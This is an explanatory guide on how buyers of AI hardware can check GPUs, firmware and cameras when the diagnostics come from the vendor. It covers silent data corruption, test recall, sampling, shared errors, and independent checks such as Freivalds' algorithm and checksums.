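# Verifying third-party AI hardware, firmware and sensors when the test instruments come from the vendor

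## The buyer's problem and the ways a defect can pass

Companies that build AI systems usually buy the hardware from someone else. Suppose a car manufacturer wants software that spots scratches on doors. It orders forty servers, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs), to train and run the software, and sixty cameras to watch the production line. When the hardware arrives, its engineers run the diagnostic program that the GPU company publishes and the calibration tool that came with the cameras, and everything passes.

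How much the engineers have learned depends on where the tests came from. The GPU company wrote the diagnostic, and the camera maker supplied both the calibration tool and its printed chart. A vendor instrument is any tool, software, reference or service that a vendor supplies for checking its own product. An independent reference is a known value, device or result whose correctness does not depend on the vendor, such as a ruler from another supplier or a multiplication done on another make of computer. With vendor instruments alone, the engineers can establish that the product and the instrument agree, but both may be wrong. A false pass occurs when a test reports a defective item as good.

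A GPU in this role is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A sensor, such as one of the cameras, turns something physical, like light or distance, into numbers. Both contain firmware, the low-level software stored in a device to start and control it.

The most awkward hardware faults cause silent data corruption (SDC), in which a chip produces a wrong result and raises no error signal. Meta reported in July 2025 that such faults occur in about one device per thousand. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same figure for Google's data centres, about 1,000 chips per million. This count is a lower bound because the tests behind it are not exhaustive. At a rate of one per thousand, there is roughly a one in four chance that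 at least one of the car manufacturer's 320 GPUs computes wrongly.

A test's recall is the share of defective items it catches. If ten GPUs in a shipment of a thousand are defective and a diagnostic finds three of them, its recall is 30%, even though 99.7% of the shipment passes.

### The parts of a test

Every test has an item, an instrument, a reference value to compare the result with, software that reports the outcome, an operator, and a choice of which items to test and when. A vendor may control any of these, and sometimes all of them. The vendor supplies the item and its firmware, and an update may replace that firmware after the test.

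The test instrument for the GPUs is a set of programs that run on the chip being tested. NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, the manual chapter on the company's test software for data centres, says the quick suite checks mainly drivers, libraries and device access, while longer suites add tests of memory, data links, arithmetic and power. A deeper package takes about five minutes in its short form and about twenty in full. Its version must match that of the installed driver, according to NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)*, so a buyer who updates the driver has to change the package too. Version 3.1.8 of the test software improved the detection of broken direct connections between GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes*, so a bad connection that passed under the older version might fail under the newer one with no change in the hardware.

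A test of bandwidth or power also needs a passing threshold. NVIDIA ships a file of default thresholds for each product. The buyer's engineers can supply their own file or set a value on the command line, which takes priority, but often the only figure they have is the one on the vendor's data sheet.

For cameras and other sensors, the reference value comes from calibration, which means comparing an instrument's readings with known values to establish its error. The source of those known values is established through traceability, an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations from the instrument to a recognised standard, with the uncertainty stated at each step. In an example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an instrument company sends its reference device to NIST, which returns it with a report on the results and their uncertainty. The company then uses the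 device to maintain a working standard and calibrates customers' units against that standard. Under NIST policy, whoever provides a measurement must support the claim that it is traceable, and whoever uses it must assess whether the claim is valid. According to NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019), a NIST test number is not evidence that another organisation's measurement is traceable, so the car manufacturer should ask the camera maker for the documented chain of calibrations rather than rely on a reference number on the certificate.

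The reporting software is often partly closed to the buyer. NVIDIA provides readable results, but it encrypts the debug log that it asks customers to keep when they escalate a failure. NVIDIA's *CPU Extended Utility Diagnostics (CPU EUD)*, which covers the company's central processors, lists three log files, one of which is also encrypted.

Buyers can usually run the ordinary tests themselves, but the vendor may take over when a fault looks serious. For one error code, which it classifies as a suspected hardware problem, NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* recommends contacting the hardware vendor, who can run its own diagnostic process. The buyer can also lose control over which units are tested. A vendor may lend a hand-picked unit for evaluation, or the buyer may test whatever was on top of the first pallet. Mitra and colleagues report that even Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective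 chips to vendors, and that it selects them with the vendor's help as the cases most worth analysing. This is a sensible way to learn about new defects, but the results cannot represent defective chips in general.

### Four routes to a false pass

A defect can get through such a test in four ways:

- The product and the instrument share an error. A camera maker calibrates its cameras against a chart printed 1% too large, and packs a copy of the same chart with every camera.
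- The test never exercises the fault. A GPU multiplies wrongly for one narrow band of numbers, and the diagnostic uses other numbers.
- The product behaves differently under test. An accelerator's firmware detects a benchmark program and runs the chip faster until the program ends.
- The report is false. The diagnostic prints "pass" for a test that the chip failed.

A product and the instrument that tests it can share an error without anyone intending it. The best-known case is the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, which its maker polished very precisely to the wrong shape using a misassembled test device. Repeating such a test does not reveal the error, because it is the same every time. Two instruments can also share an error if one was derived from the other or the same people designed both. Mitra and colleagues report cases in which chip vendors and the operators of large data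 centres used tests that were too similar, which made it harder to estimate how many defective chips had escaped detection.

A test can miss a fault even when nobody cheats. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, about 18 billion billion. An arithmetic unit that multiplied two billion pairs a second would need more than 290 years to try them all, and a GPU has thousands of such units. For this reason, Meta calls it impractical to test the full range of data values, and adds that faults also depend on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. Some devices fail a computational check only after months of use. Any real diagnostic therefore covers only a selection of values and conditions. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that NVIDIA's tools caught 30% of the defective GPUs that the Chinese company ByteDance had confirmed in production.

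A saboteur can deliberately get a defect past the tests in the same way. A hardware Trojan is a circuit change that makes a chip misbehave under chosen conditions, and its designer will choose conditions that the usual tests do not create. More tests with more varied data improve the odds of catching an accidental defect, because it was not designed around the buyer's tests. They help much less against a saboteur who has read the published test manual and needs to hide only one rare trigger.

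Somebody has to deliberately write firmware that recognises a benchmark, but hardware can also behave differently under test for purely physical reasons. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to programs running on defective GPUs, the error rates of two of them went down, probably because the extra code changed the timing of the calculation and so hid the fault. NVIDIA's deeper diagnostic package must not run on a GPU that is serving ordinary work, and it can pause other monitoring while it runs. It may therefore miss a fault that appears only in a busy machine, even if nobody has tried to hide the fault.

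A test report can mislead a buyer even when the vendor hasn't knowingly reported a failure as a pass. If a required program is missing from the buyer's machine, the result is "skip", which according to NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) Plugin* means that the test produced no hardware result. An engineer whose script looks only for the word "fail" will record the untested GPU as good. This is the easiest false pass to prevent. NVIDIA advises customers to have their scripts read the warnings, skipped tests and errors for each device, because the program's single exit code cannot express them.

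### The supply chain and where tests occur

"The vendor" is rarely one company. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the firm designs its chips and hires other companies for every phase of manufacturing. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble, test and package the final products. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. A server may then go to a cloud operator that rents it out by the hour to tenants who may never see the machine.

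Engineers start testing before any chip exists, by simulating the design. A result for one block may not hold for the whole chip. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated one block of NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public, and sent it 31 requests without proof of permission. The block accepted them all and forwarded 30 to the internal units that the researchers were monitoring. Another circuit in the finished chip may stop such requests before they reach the block, so the company that puts the block into a larger product has to check again whether there is a security hole.

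After fabrication, manufacturers test chips at set voltages, frequencies and temperatures. Time is the main constraint, and manufacturers often regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's fleet are found during their lifetime to have defects that these tests missed, compared with published industry targets of 100 to 500 per million. They based the estimate on chips that Google had replaced, few of which were fully diagnosed.

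Server makers and data centre operators test again after assembly and installation. On one server platform that Google uses widely, a few days of tests between installation and the first real work found 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective. Later tests found 29%, analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks inside important applications found the remaining 10%. Most of the defective machines had therefore passed the tests on arrival. Some of their chips probably became defective only later, so the 12% probably understates the recall of the early tests.

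A buyer who tests hardware at the factory gate, at the server maker and in the data centre, using the same software each time, has repeated one test three times. Dell, for example, sells servers with NVIDIA GPUs and shows its customers how to run NVIDIA's diagnostic on them. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article warns that the diagnostic might miss errors that are unusual, tied to a particular workload or slow to appear.

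### Why vendors supply the instruments

The first good reason for this arrangement is that the vendor knows the design. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated permanent faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. The work took more than three million hours of simulator time and required the gate-level design, which ordinary buyers do not have. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions took the form of infinities or "not a number" values, so a buyer who screened results for those alone would miss nearly all of the corruption, and would have had trouble finding that out without the vendor.

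Vendors can also reach circuits that ordinary programs do not. Many chips contain scan chains, which link the chip's internal storage cells so that a tester can load a pattern, let the logic run and read out the new state. Engineers can generate these patterns automatically and calculate what share of modelled faults they cover, which they cannot do for most ordinary test programs. Intel offers scan tests for processors already in service. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* page, these tests detect problems that the usual error-checking codes miss, and Intel provides a separate test file for each version of a processor. An outsider could not easily write that file. However, the fault models behind the patterns are crude. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one large class of defects, more than 90% of the defective chips that scan tests catch are caught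 partly by luck.

Vendors also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Detailed layouts and test patterns would reveal to competitors how a chip works, and access to its internal state could help an attacker. But secrecy leaves the buyer able to see only what the vendor chooses to expose. A very large customer can reduce that dependence by building its own tools, which the car manufacturer with forty servers is unlikely to do. When Meta added AMD accelerators to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's, AMD's monitoring data at first lagged behind NVIDIA's. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's engineers made up for this with their own analysis tools, which work on both makes and allow side-by-side comparison.

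Vendors can fail to confirm a defect despite their access. They could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google sent back for analysis. Some of those chips were probably sound, because Google sometimes returned a whole group when it could not tell which chip had failed. In other cases the vendor could not run Google's full workload, for technical or legal reasons, and instead used versions of its factory tests, which the chip had already passed. Another 29% of the returned chips failed tests that they had passed when new.

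NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), a guide to returning faulty boards, treats a pass on the company's field diagnostic as a sign that the hardware is in good condition and that the software may be to blame. It also asks customers who disagree for evidence, partly so that NVIDIA can correct any weakness in the test. A buyer can gather the evidence it suggests without the diagnostic, by putting a known good board in the suspect board's place, then moving the suspect board to another machine and seeing whether the failure follows it.

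## What a passed test shows: probability, sampling and shared errors

A pass makes it less likely that a GPU is defective, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount. It needs the prior defect rate, which is the share of items that were defective before anyone tested them, and the test's recall. Call these d and r, and suppose for now that the test never fails a sound item. Then:

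chance that an item is defective, given that it passed = d(1 − r) / (1 − dr)

The numerator is the share of all items that are defective and still pass the test, and the denominator is the share of all items that pass.

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 GPUs, of which 10 are defective. A diagnostic with 30% recall catches three and leaves seven in service, among 9,997 that passed. One with 70% recall leaves three. The chance that a GPU that passed is defective falls from 1 in 1,000 before testing to about 1 in 1,400 with the weaker test and about 1 in 3,300 with the stronger one.

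Those odds look reassuring mainly because defects were rare to begin with. Someone buying a single GPU could have been 99.9% sure it was not defective without running any test. Undetected defects matter more when many GPUs work on one job, because a single defective GPU can spoil the whole result. For the car manufacturer's 320 GPUs, the chance that at least one is defective is roughly one in four before testing. If all 320 pass, that chance falls to 20% if the diagnostic has 30% recall, and to 9% if it has 70%.

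The prior defect rate, d, is uncertain. Mitra and colleagues report that the rate of chips that silently corrupt data ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 of Google's computing platforms, or roughly 3 to 19 in a fleet of 10,000. They warn that some of the low figures may reflect immature tests rather than better chips. A buyer who takes d from such a table therefore also relies on the recall of somebody else's tests.

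Real tests also fail some sound items, which hardly changes what a pass means but can greatly change what a failure means. Suppose ten GPUs in a batch of about 10,000 are defective. A diagnostic with 70% recall that also fails 0.1% of sound GPUs will flag seven defective GPUs and about ten good ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a more extreme case from medicine. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder in question affects about one baby in 250,000, so with the paper's estimated false alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance that she had it was only about 5%. It makes sense to retest a GPU that fails, but a pass the second time does not show that it is sound, because the fault may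 be intermittent.

### Running a second test

Suppose the buyer runs a second diagnostic, also with 70% recall, on everything that passed the first. If its misses are independent of the first test's, it will on average catch 70% of the three remaining defective GPUs and leave 0.9. If it misses the same defects as the first, it will catch none of them and leave all three.

Two independently developed tests can still miss the same items, because some faults are harder to provoke than others. Suppose five of the ten defective GPUs have obvious faults, which each test catches 95% of the time, and five have subtle faults, which each test catches 45% of the time. The average recall is still 70%. After two tests, the expected number of defective GPUs left is 5 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.55<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.5. The first test removes most of the GPUs with obvious faults, so the second test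 catches less than 70% of the rest on average. In general, the share of defective items that two such tests both miss is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> plus the variance of recall across items, where r is the average recall.

This effect can be large. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendor diagnostics with a recall of about 70% in earlier production use caught only two of eight defective GPUs that had already passed screening. A buyer who multiplies published recall figures will usually be too optimistic.

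### Faults that come and go

The calculations so far treat a test as a single event, but many faults appear in only some runs. If a fault shows in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the buyer needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a fault shows in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single run would miss it 98% of the time, and 50 runs would miss it 36% of the time. A rate of 2% is realistic, since Lei and colleagues describe a faulty GPU that went wrong in one of 50 identical runs.

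Some faults are far rarer. Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had first exposed each of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and found that the share of repetitions producing an error ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%. At the lowest rate, the buyer would need about 300 million repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If each took one second, the test would last more than nine years. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a stress test of fixed length is not a reliable basis for accepting a GPU.

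Google's figures for accelerators running real training work support the same conclusion. Mitra and colleagues found that the median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. They call this frequent, and it is compared with errors from stray radiation. But if errors came at a steady rate, a week of continuous checking would have only a 14% chance of catching one, and reaching 95% would take about four and a half months. These estimates are rough, because errors that come in bursts would change them.

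The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which can be far from true. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU that a diagnostic had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the diagnostic reported the same fault. A buyer who ran 149 tests in the afternoon after that reboot would have learned much less than the formula implies. Spreading the runs over several weeks and varying the temperature and workload makes them more nearly independent.

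### What a clean record allows a buyer to say

Often the buyer doesn't know p and has only a run of clean results. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This follows from setting the earlier formula, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, equal to 0.05, which gives p of about 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 150 clean runs, the buyer can say the failure rate is probably below 2%. The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time.

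The rule is common in medicine, where a drug trial may end without a case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool such trials, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, but says to consider first how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were and how long the researchers followed the patients. The same caution applies to hardware. Three thousand clean runs of a diagnostic put an upper limit on the rate of failures it can detect under the conditions in which it ran, but not on the rate of wrong results it never checks.

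*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. Applying it to subgroups is useful for hardware buyers too. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs took place on a hot GPU, the limit is 0.1% for all runs together but 10% for hot GPUs. A buyer whose data centre runs hot all summer should use the 10% limit.

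The rule gives almost no protection against a saboteur, who can choose a trigger that the tests never produce. If a hardware Trojan activates only on a date next year, or after a sequence of commands that the test never sends, the failure rate under test is zero, and clean trials give no information about the rate in use, however many are run.

For accidental defects, the rule of three can be too pessimistic, because it ignores what the buyer already knew. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the older agent's known risk of 0.15%. When they instead assumed beforehand that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, the limit fell to 0.11%.

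If a buyer tests 50 GPUs and finds nothing wrong, then by the rule of three the defect rate could still be as high as 6%, while experience from large fleets suggests something nearer 0.1%. It is reasonable to rely on that experience for an ordinary shipment of a familiar product, but riskier for a new design or a batch that may have gone wrong in the factory, because the older figures may not apply.

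### Testing part of a shipment

Testing every unit takes time, so buyers often test a sample. Suppose a shipment of 1,000 sensors contains 10 bad ones, and the buyer picks 50 at random and tests them perfectly. The chance that the sample contains none of the bad units is close to:

(1 − n/N)<sup>D</sup>

Here n is the sample size, N the size of the shipment and D the number of bad units. With these numbers, the chance that the sample contains no bad units is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The buyer would have to test about 260 sensors for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

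The sample size a buyer needs depends on how many units are bad. If only one of the 1,000 units is bad, a sample of 50 misses it 95% of the time, and the buyer must test 950 units to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 200 are bad, perhaps because one production line loaded the wrong firmware, a sample of 14 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore good for catching a mistake that affects much of a shipment, but not for finding a single GPU that computes wrongly.

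An imperfect test makes a sample even less likely to catch a bad unit. If the test has recall r, the chance of finding nothing becomes roughly (1 − rn/N)<sup>D</sup>. With a sample of 50 and 30% recall, the buyer finds no bad unit 86% of the time. Running the same test on all 1,000 units would find at least one bad unit 97% of the time, but would miss seven of the ten bad units on average. A buyer who finds one bad unit this way should treat it as evidence about the rest of the shipment rather than simply replace it.

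All of these figures depend on every unit having the same chance of selection. If the vendor picks the sample, the formula no longer applies. A vendor who has already tested the shipment can choose 50 units that passed, and the buyer will find nothing wrong however many bad units remain. An honest vendor can also bias the sample by sending units from the batch that factory staff know best. The nearest pallet is not a random sample either, since its units often come from one production run.

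This is easy to fix. The buyer asks for the full list of serial numbers, waits until the vendor has committed to the shipment, and then uses a random number generator to choose which units to test. If the vendor supplies several test instruments, the buyer can choose among those at random too. If the test can detect the alteration, random selection also helps against a saboteur who has altered some of the units, since the saboteur can't know in advance which ones will be tested.

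### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a measurement reduces random error. If single readings typically scatter by an amount s around their average, the average of n readings scatters by only s/√n. But an error that is the same in every reading, called a bias, stays where it was. With a bias of b, the typical error of the average is:

√(b<sup>2</sup> + s<sup>2</sup>/n)

In the earlier camera example, the maker's calibration chart is 1% too large. A line that should be 100 mm long is really 101 mm, so a camera calibrated on the chart will report a 100 mm scratch as about 99 mm. If single readings scatter by 0.5 mm, the typical error of one reading is 1.12 mm. Averaging 100 readings reduces it to 1.00 mm, and averaging a million would reduce it no further. The average stays steady at about 99 mm, which may make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

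Measuring a scratch with more cameras doesn't help if the maker calibrated them all with copies of the same inaccurate chart. If the chart is off by 1%, sixty cameras will all give the same length, and it will be wrong by 1%. If each camera had its own chart, with an unrelated printing error of about 1%, the average of the sixty would typically be wrong by only 0.13%. Measuring the scratch once with a good ruler from another supplier would expose the shared error.

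Comparing computers has a similar limit. To locate a defective GPU, Zheng and colleagues have separate groups of machines repeat the same training steps and look for a group whose results differ. This works as long as at least one group is healthy. If every group produces the same wrong result, the comparison finds nothing, and engineers have to use known-good machines and the vendor's diagnostics. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That assumption is fair for physical damage to individual chips, but a design mistake or firmware bug is present in every copy.

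Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in backup equipment. A nuclear plant may have two emergency pumps in case one fails, but a technician who fits the wrong seal to both can make both fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together and that the rest are independent.

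The model also applies to testing if we count a missed defect as a failure. If several tests each miss three of the ten defective GPUs and β is 50%, half of each test's misses, 1.5 GPUs on average, have faults that none of the tests can catch. Each test also misses 1.5 of the other 8.5, or about 18%. Two tests will both miss about 18% of 18% of those 8.5, or 0.26 GPUs, so about 1.8 defective GPUs remain. The table gives the expected number left for other values of β.

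| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | After one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When β is 50%, a third test helps very little, and further tests of the same kind can never bring the expected total below 1.5. The buyer would do better to use the time for a test that works differently.

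The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which components might fail together by looking at whether they are alike in respects such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Two diagnostics from the same GPU company, running through the same driver on the same machine, are alike in most of these respects. A buyer should start by assuming that they miss many of the same faults.

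### The two missing numbers

None of these formulas can give a test's true recall or how often two tests miss the same defective items. Recall is the share of all defective items that a test detects, and nobody knows how many there are, because an item that every test misses looks just like a sound one. A fall in new detections doesn't show that few defective items remain. Mitra and colleagues describe many situations in which Google's tests seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer defective chips, until further tests found numerous others.

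One possible solution is to compare the results of two tests, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two independent tests with 70% recall each examine all 10,000 GPUs. Each finds seven of the ten defective GPUs, and on average 4.9 appear on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives the correct number, 7 × 7 / 4.9 = 10. But if both tests miss the same three defective GPUs, the lists are identical and the estimate is 7 × 7 / 7 = 7. Each test then appears to have perfect recall, although three defective GPUs remain in service.

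To correct the estimate, the car manufacturer would need to know how strongly the tests depend on each other, which requires knowing about defects that both tests missed. Nuclear engineers estimate common-cause failure rates from records of past failures across many plants. But the manufacturer has only 320 GPUs, and the most likely number of defective ones is zero, so its own results can't provide this information.

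## Checking an accelerator's arithmetic without the vendor's tools

A buyer can check much of an accelerator's arithmetic without relying on how many faults a diagnostic catches. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and checking the product of two matrices takes far less computation than calculating it. The buyer can write the checking program and run it on another company's processor. The program can check real jobs as well as test data, so the buyer doesn't have to guess which values will trigger a fault.

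### Freivalds' algorithm

Suppose a GPU receives two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check C:

1. Draw a vector r, which is a column of n numbers, by tossing a coin to make each number 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
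3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Accept C if the two answers agree and reject it if they differ.

In exact arithmetic a correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. The two answers differ by Dr, so a wrong C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Since C is wrong, D has some entry d that is not zero, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then:

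d × r<sub>j</sub> + s

Here s is the total of the other terms in that row. If we toss the coin for r<sub>j</sub> last, s is already fixed, and the entry will be s if r<sub>j</sub> is 0 and s + d if r<sub>j</sub> is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely outcomes exposes the error. With a new r each round, a wrong C passes k rounds with a probability of at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

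Ji, Mascagni and Li's *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) contains a small example. A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6), so the correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A memory fault swaps the two columns, and the chip returns (6, 5) and (6, 7). There are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the error:

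| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Rejected |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Rejected |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Passes |

The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Computing AB in the ordinary way takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> additions and multiplications, or 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> when n is 4,096. One round of the check takes three matrix–vector multiplications of about 2n<sup>2</sup> operations each. Twenty rounds take about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations, or 1.5% of the operations needed to compute AB.

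On an accelerator, the check takes longer than this count suggests. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) timed ten rounds on the same chip as the multiplication. At n = 4,096, the rounds need only 0.7% as many operations as the multiplication, but they took 8.1% as long on an NVIDIA H100 and 14.3% as long on an AMD MI300X. These chips are most efficient on large square matrices, and multiplying a matrix by a few vectors leaves much of the hardware idle while data loads. At n = 32,768, the rounds took about half a percent as long as the multiplication on both chips. Veit ran the ten vectors together as one narrow matrix; running them one after another raised the H100's figure at n = 4,096 from 8% to 55%.

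*Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing the work of language models, points out that checking the product of a matrix and a single vector takes as much work as computing it. This limits the method for a chatbot that produces one word at a time for one user, but it matters less to the car manufacturer, which can train its scratch detector on many images at once.

### Choosing r after the result

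A saboteur who knows r in advance can build a wrong answer that passes the check. If r is (1, 1), swapping the columns in the example goes undetected. In a larger matrix, the saboteur can add 5 to one entry and subtract 5 from another in the same row if r has a 1 for both columns. Where r has a 0, the saboteur can change anything in the corresponding column.

The buyer therefore has to freeze C, for example by copying it into memory that the GPU cannot reach, before drawing r with their own random number generator. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses this order in a system for computing on secret data with untrusted GPUs. Protected code freezes the claimed C, draws a secret vector, runs the check and then uses only the frozen copy, so that nobody can substitute a different C after the check.

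The order matters less for accidental faults, which don't adapt to r. The buyer should still keep drawing new vectors, because a fault that one vector misses will stay undetected for as long as the buyer reuses that vector.

The check also has to run on hardware the buyer trusts. A sabotaged GPU that computes both sides of the comparison can report that they agree. Even on a GPU that hasn't been sabotaged, a faulty software library can hide an error by distorting the original multiplication and the check in the same way. A central processor from another company avoids both problems. At n = 4,096 it has to perform about two billion operations, which takes a modern server well under a second, but it also has to receive C, which is about 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Each chip checked itself in Veit's timings, so they indicate only how long it takes to find accidental faults.

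If checking every product is too slow, the buyer can check a random selection, chosen after the GPU has returned its results. This will probably catch a GPU that corrupts many products but not one that corrupts a single product.

### Checksums inside the multiplication

In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a related method called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It adds a row of column totals to A and a column of row totals to B. Multiplying the enlarged matrices produces C along with the totals that its rows and columns should have.

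In the example, the rows of C should add up to 11 and 13, and both columns should add up to 12. Suppose the chip returns 9 where the answer is 7. The second row then adds up to 15 instead of 13, and the first column to 14 instead of 12. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and it is 2 too large, so the program can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

In exact arithmetic, these totals catch every error that affects a single entry, whereas one round of Freivalds' algorithm may catch it only half the time. However, the totals miss errors that cancel out, such as the swapped columns, which leave the row totals at 11 and 13 and the column totals at 12. Ji and colleagues note that swapped rows or columns are a common result of faults in the circuits that select memory addresses. A saboteur can also make errors cancel anywhere in a matrix by choosing two rows and two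 columns, adding an amount to two diagonally opposite entries where they cross, and subtracting it from the other two. At n = 4,096, only 8,192 totals constrain about 16.8 million entries, so a saboteur has a great many ways to do this.

Checking the row totals is the same as running Freivalds' algorithm with a vector of all ones. The weakness comes from using the same vector every time, so choosing a random vector after the accelerator returns its result removes it.

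### Rounding and tolerances

The examples so far use whole numbers, which a computer can compare exactly. *Maverick* gives a stronger guarantee for arithmetic modulo a prime number p, where only the remainder after division by p matters. If the buyer draws each entry of r at random from all p possible values, a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near two billion, one round gives a stronger guarantee than 20 rounds of coin tosses.

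AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Computing A(Br) and Cr involves different intermediate results and therefore different rounding errors, so the two answers usually differ slightly even on a healthy chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the check therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will ignore.

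The buyer can sometimes avoid rounding in a test by filling A and B with small whole numbers. If all entries are between −8 and 8, no total in a multiplication with n = 4,096 can exceed 262,144, and 32-bit floating point represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. A chip that adds and returns its results in that format should give exactly the right answer. But this test covers few values, so it could miss a defect. When Lei and colleagues scaled the inputs to a multiplication on a defective GPU, the errors appeared only in certain ranges.

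Checking real workloads requires a tolerance for rounding error, and the usual formula for setting it fails in the number formats that AI training uses most. The formula is valid only if n multiplied by the format's rounding unit is at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, calculate that when n is 4,096, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they used the formula with bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

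They also tried checksums in 32-bit arithmetic on fifteen machines they already knew were faulty. The checksums raised frequent alarms on only one. The researchers suggest that the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance or outside the matrix multiplications. The check may also have made the faults rarer by reducing the load on the chips.

A buyer can instead set the tolerance by measurement. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) ran 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications on a healthy NVIDIA T4 GPU, recorded how far the row totals disagreed, and extrapolated to a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the results. The check caught 76% of flips in the exponent, which sets the scale of a number, and 78% of flips in the sign. It caught 5% of flips in the higher bits of the mantissa, which holds the digits, and none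 in the lowest bits, even with four flips at once. A tolerance about 15% lower would have caught 80% of the exponent flips but caused more false alarms. These figures come from planted errors on one model of GPU, so they don't measure what share of real defects the check would catch.

Khosla also found a mistake that a buyer could easily repeat. Some flips made the difference between the totals overflow, so it was no longer an ordinary number. The analysis program tested only whether the difference exceeded the tolerance. For these values the test came out false, so the program counted some of the worst errors as passes. A checking program should reject any result that is not finite.

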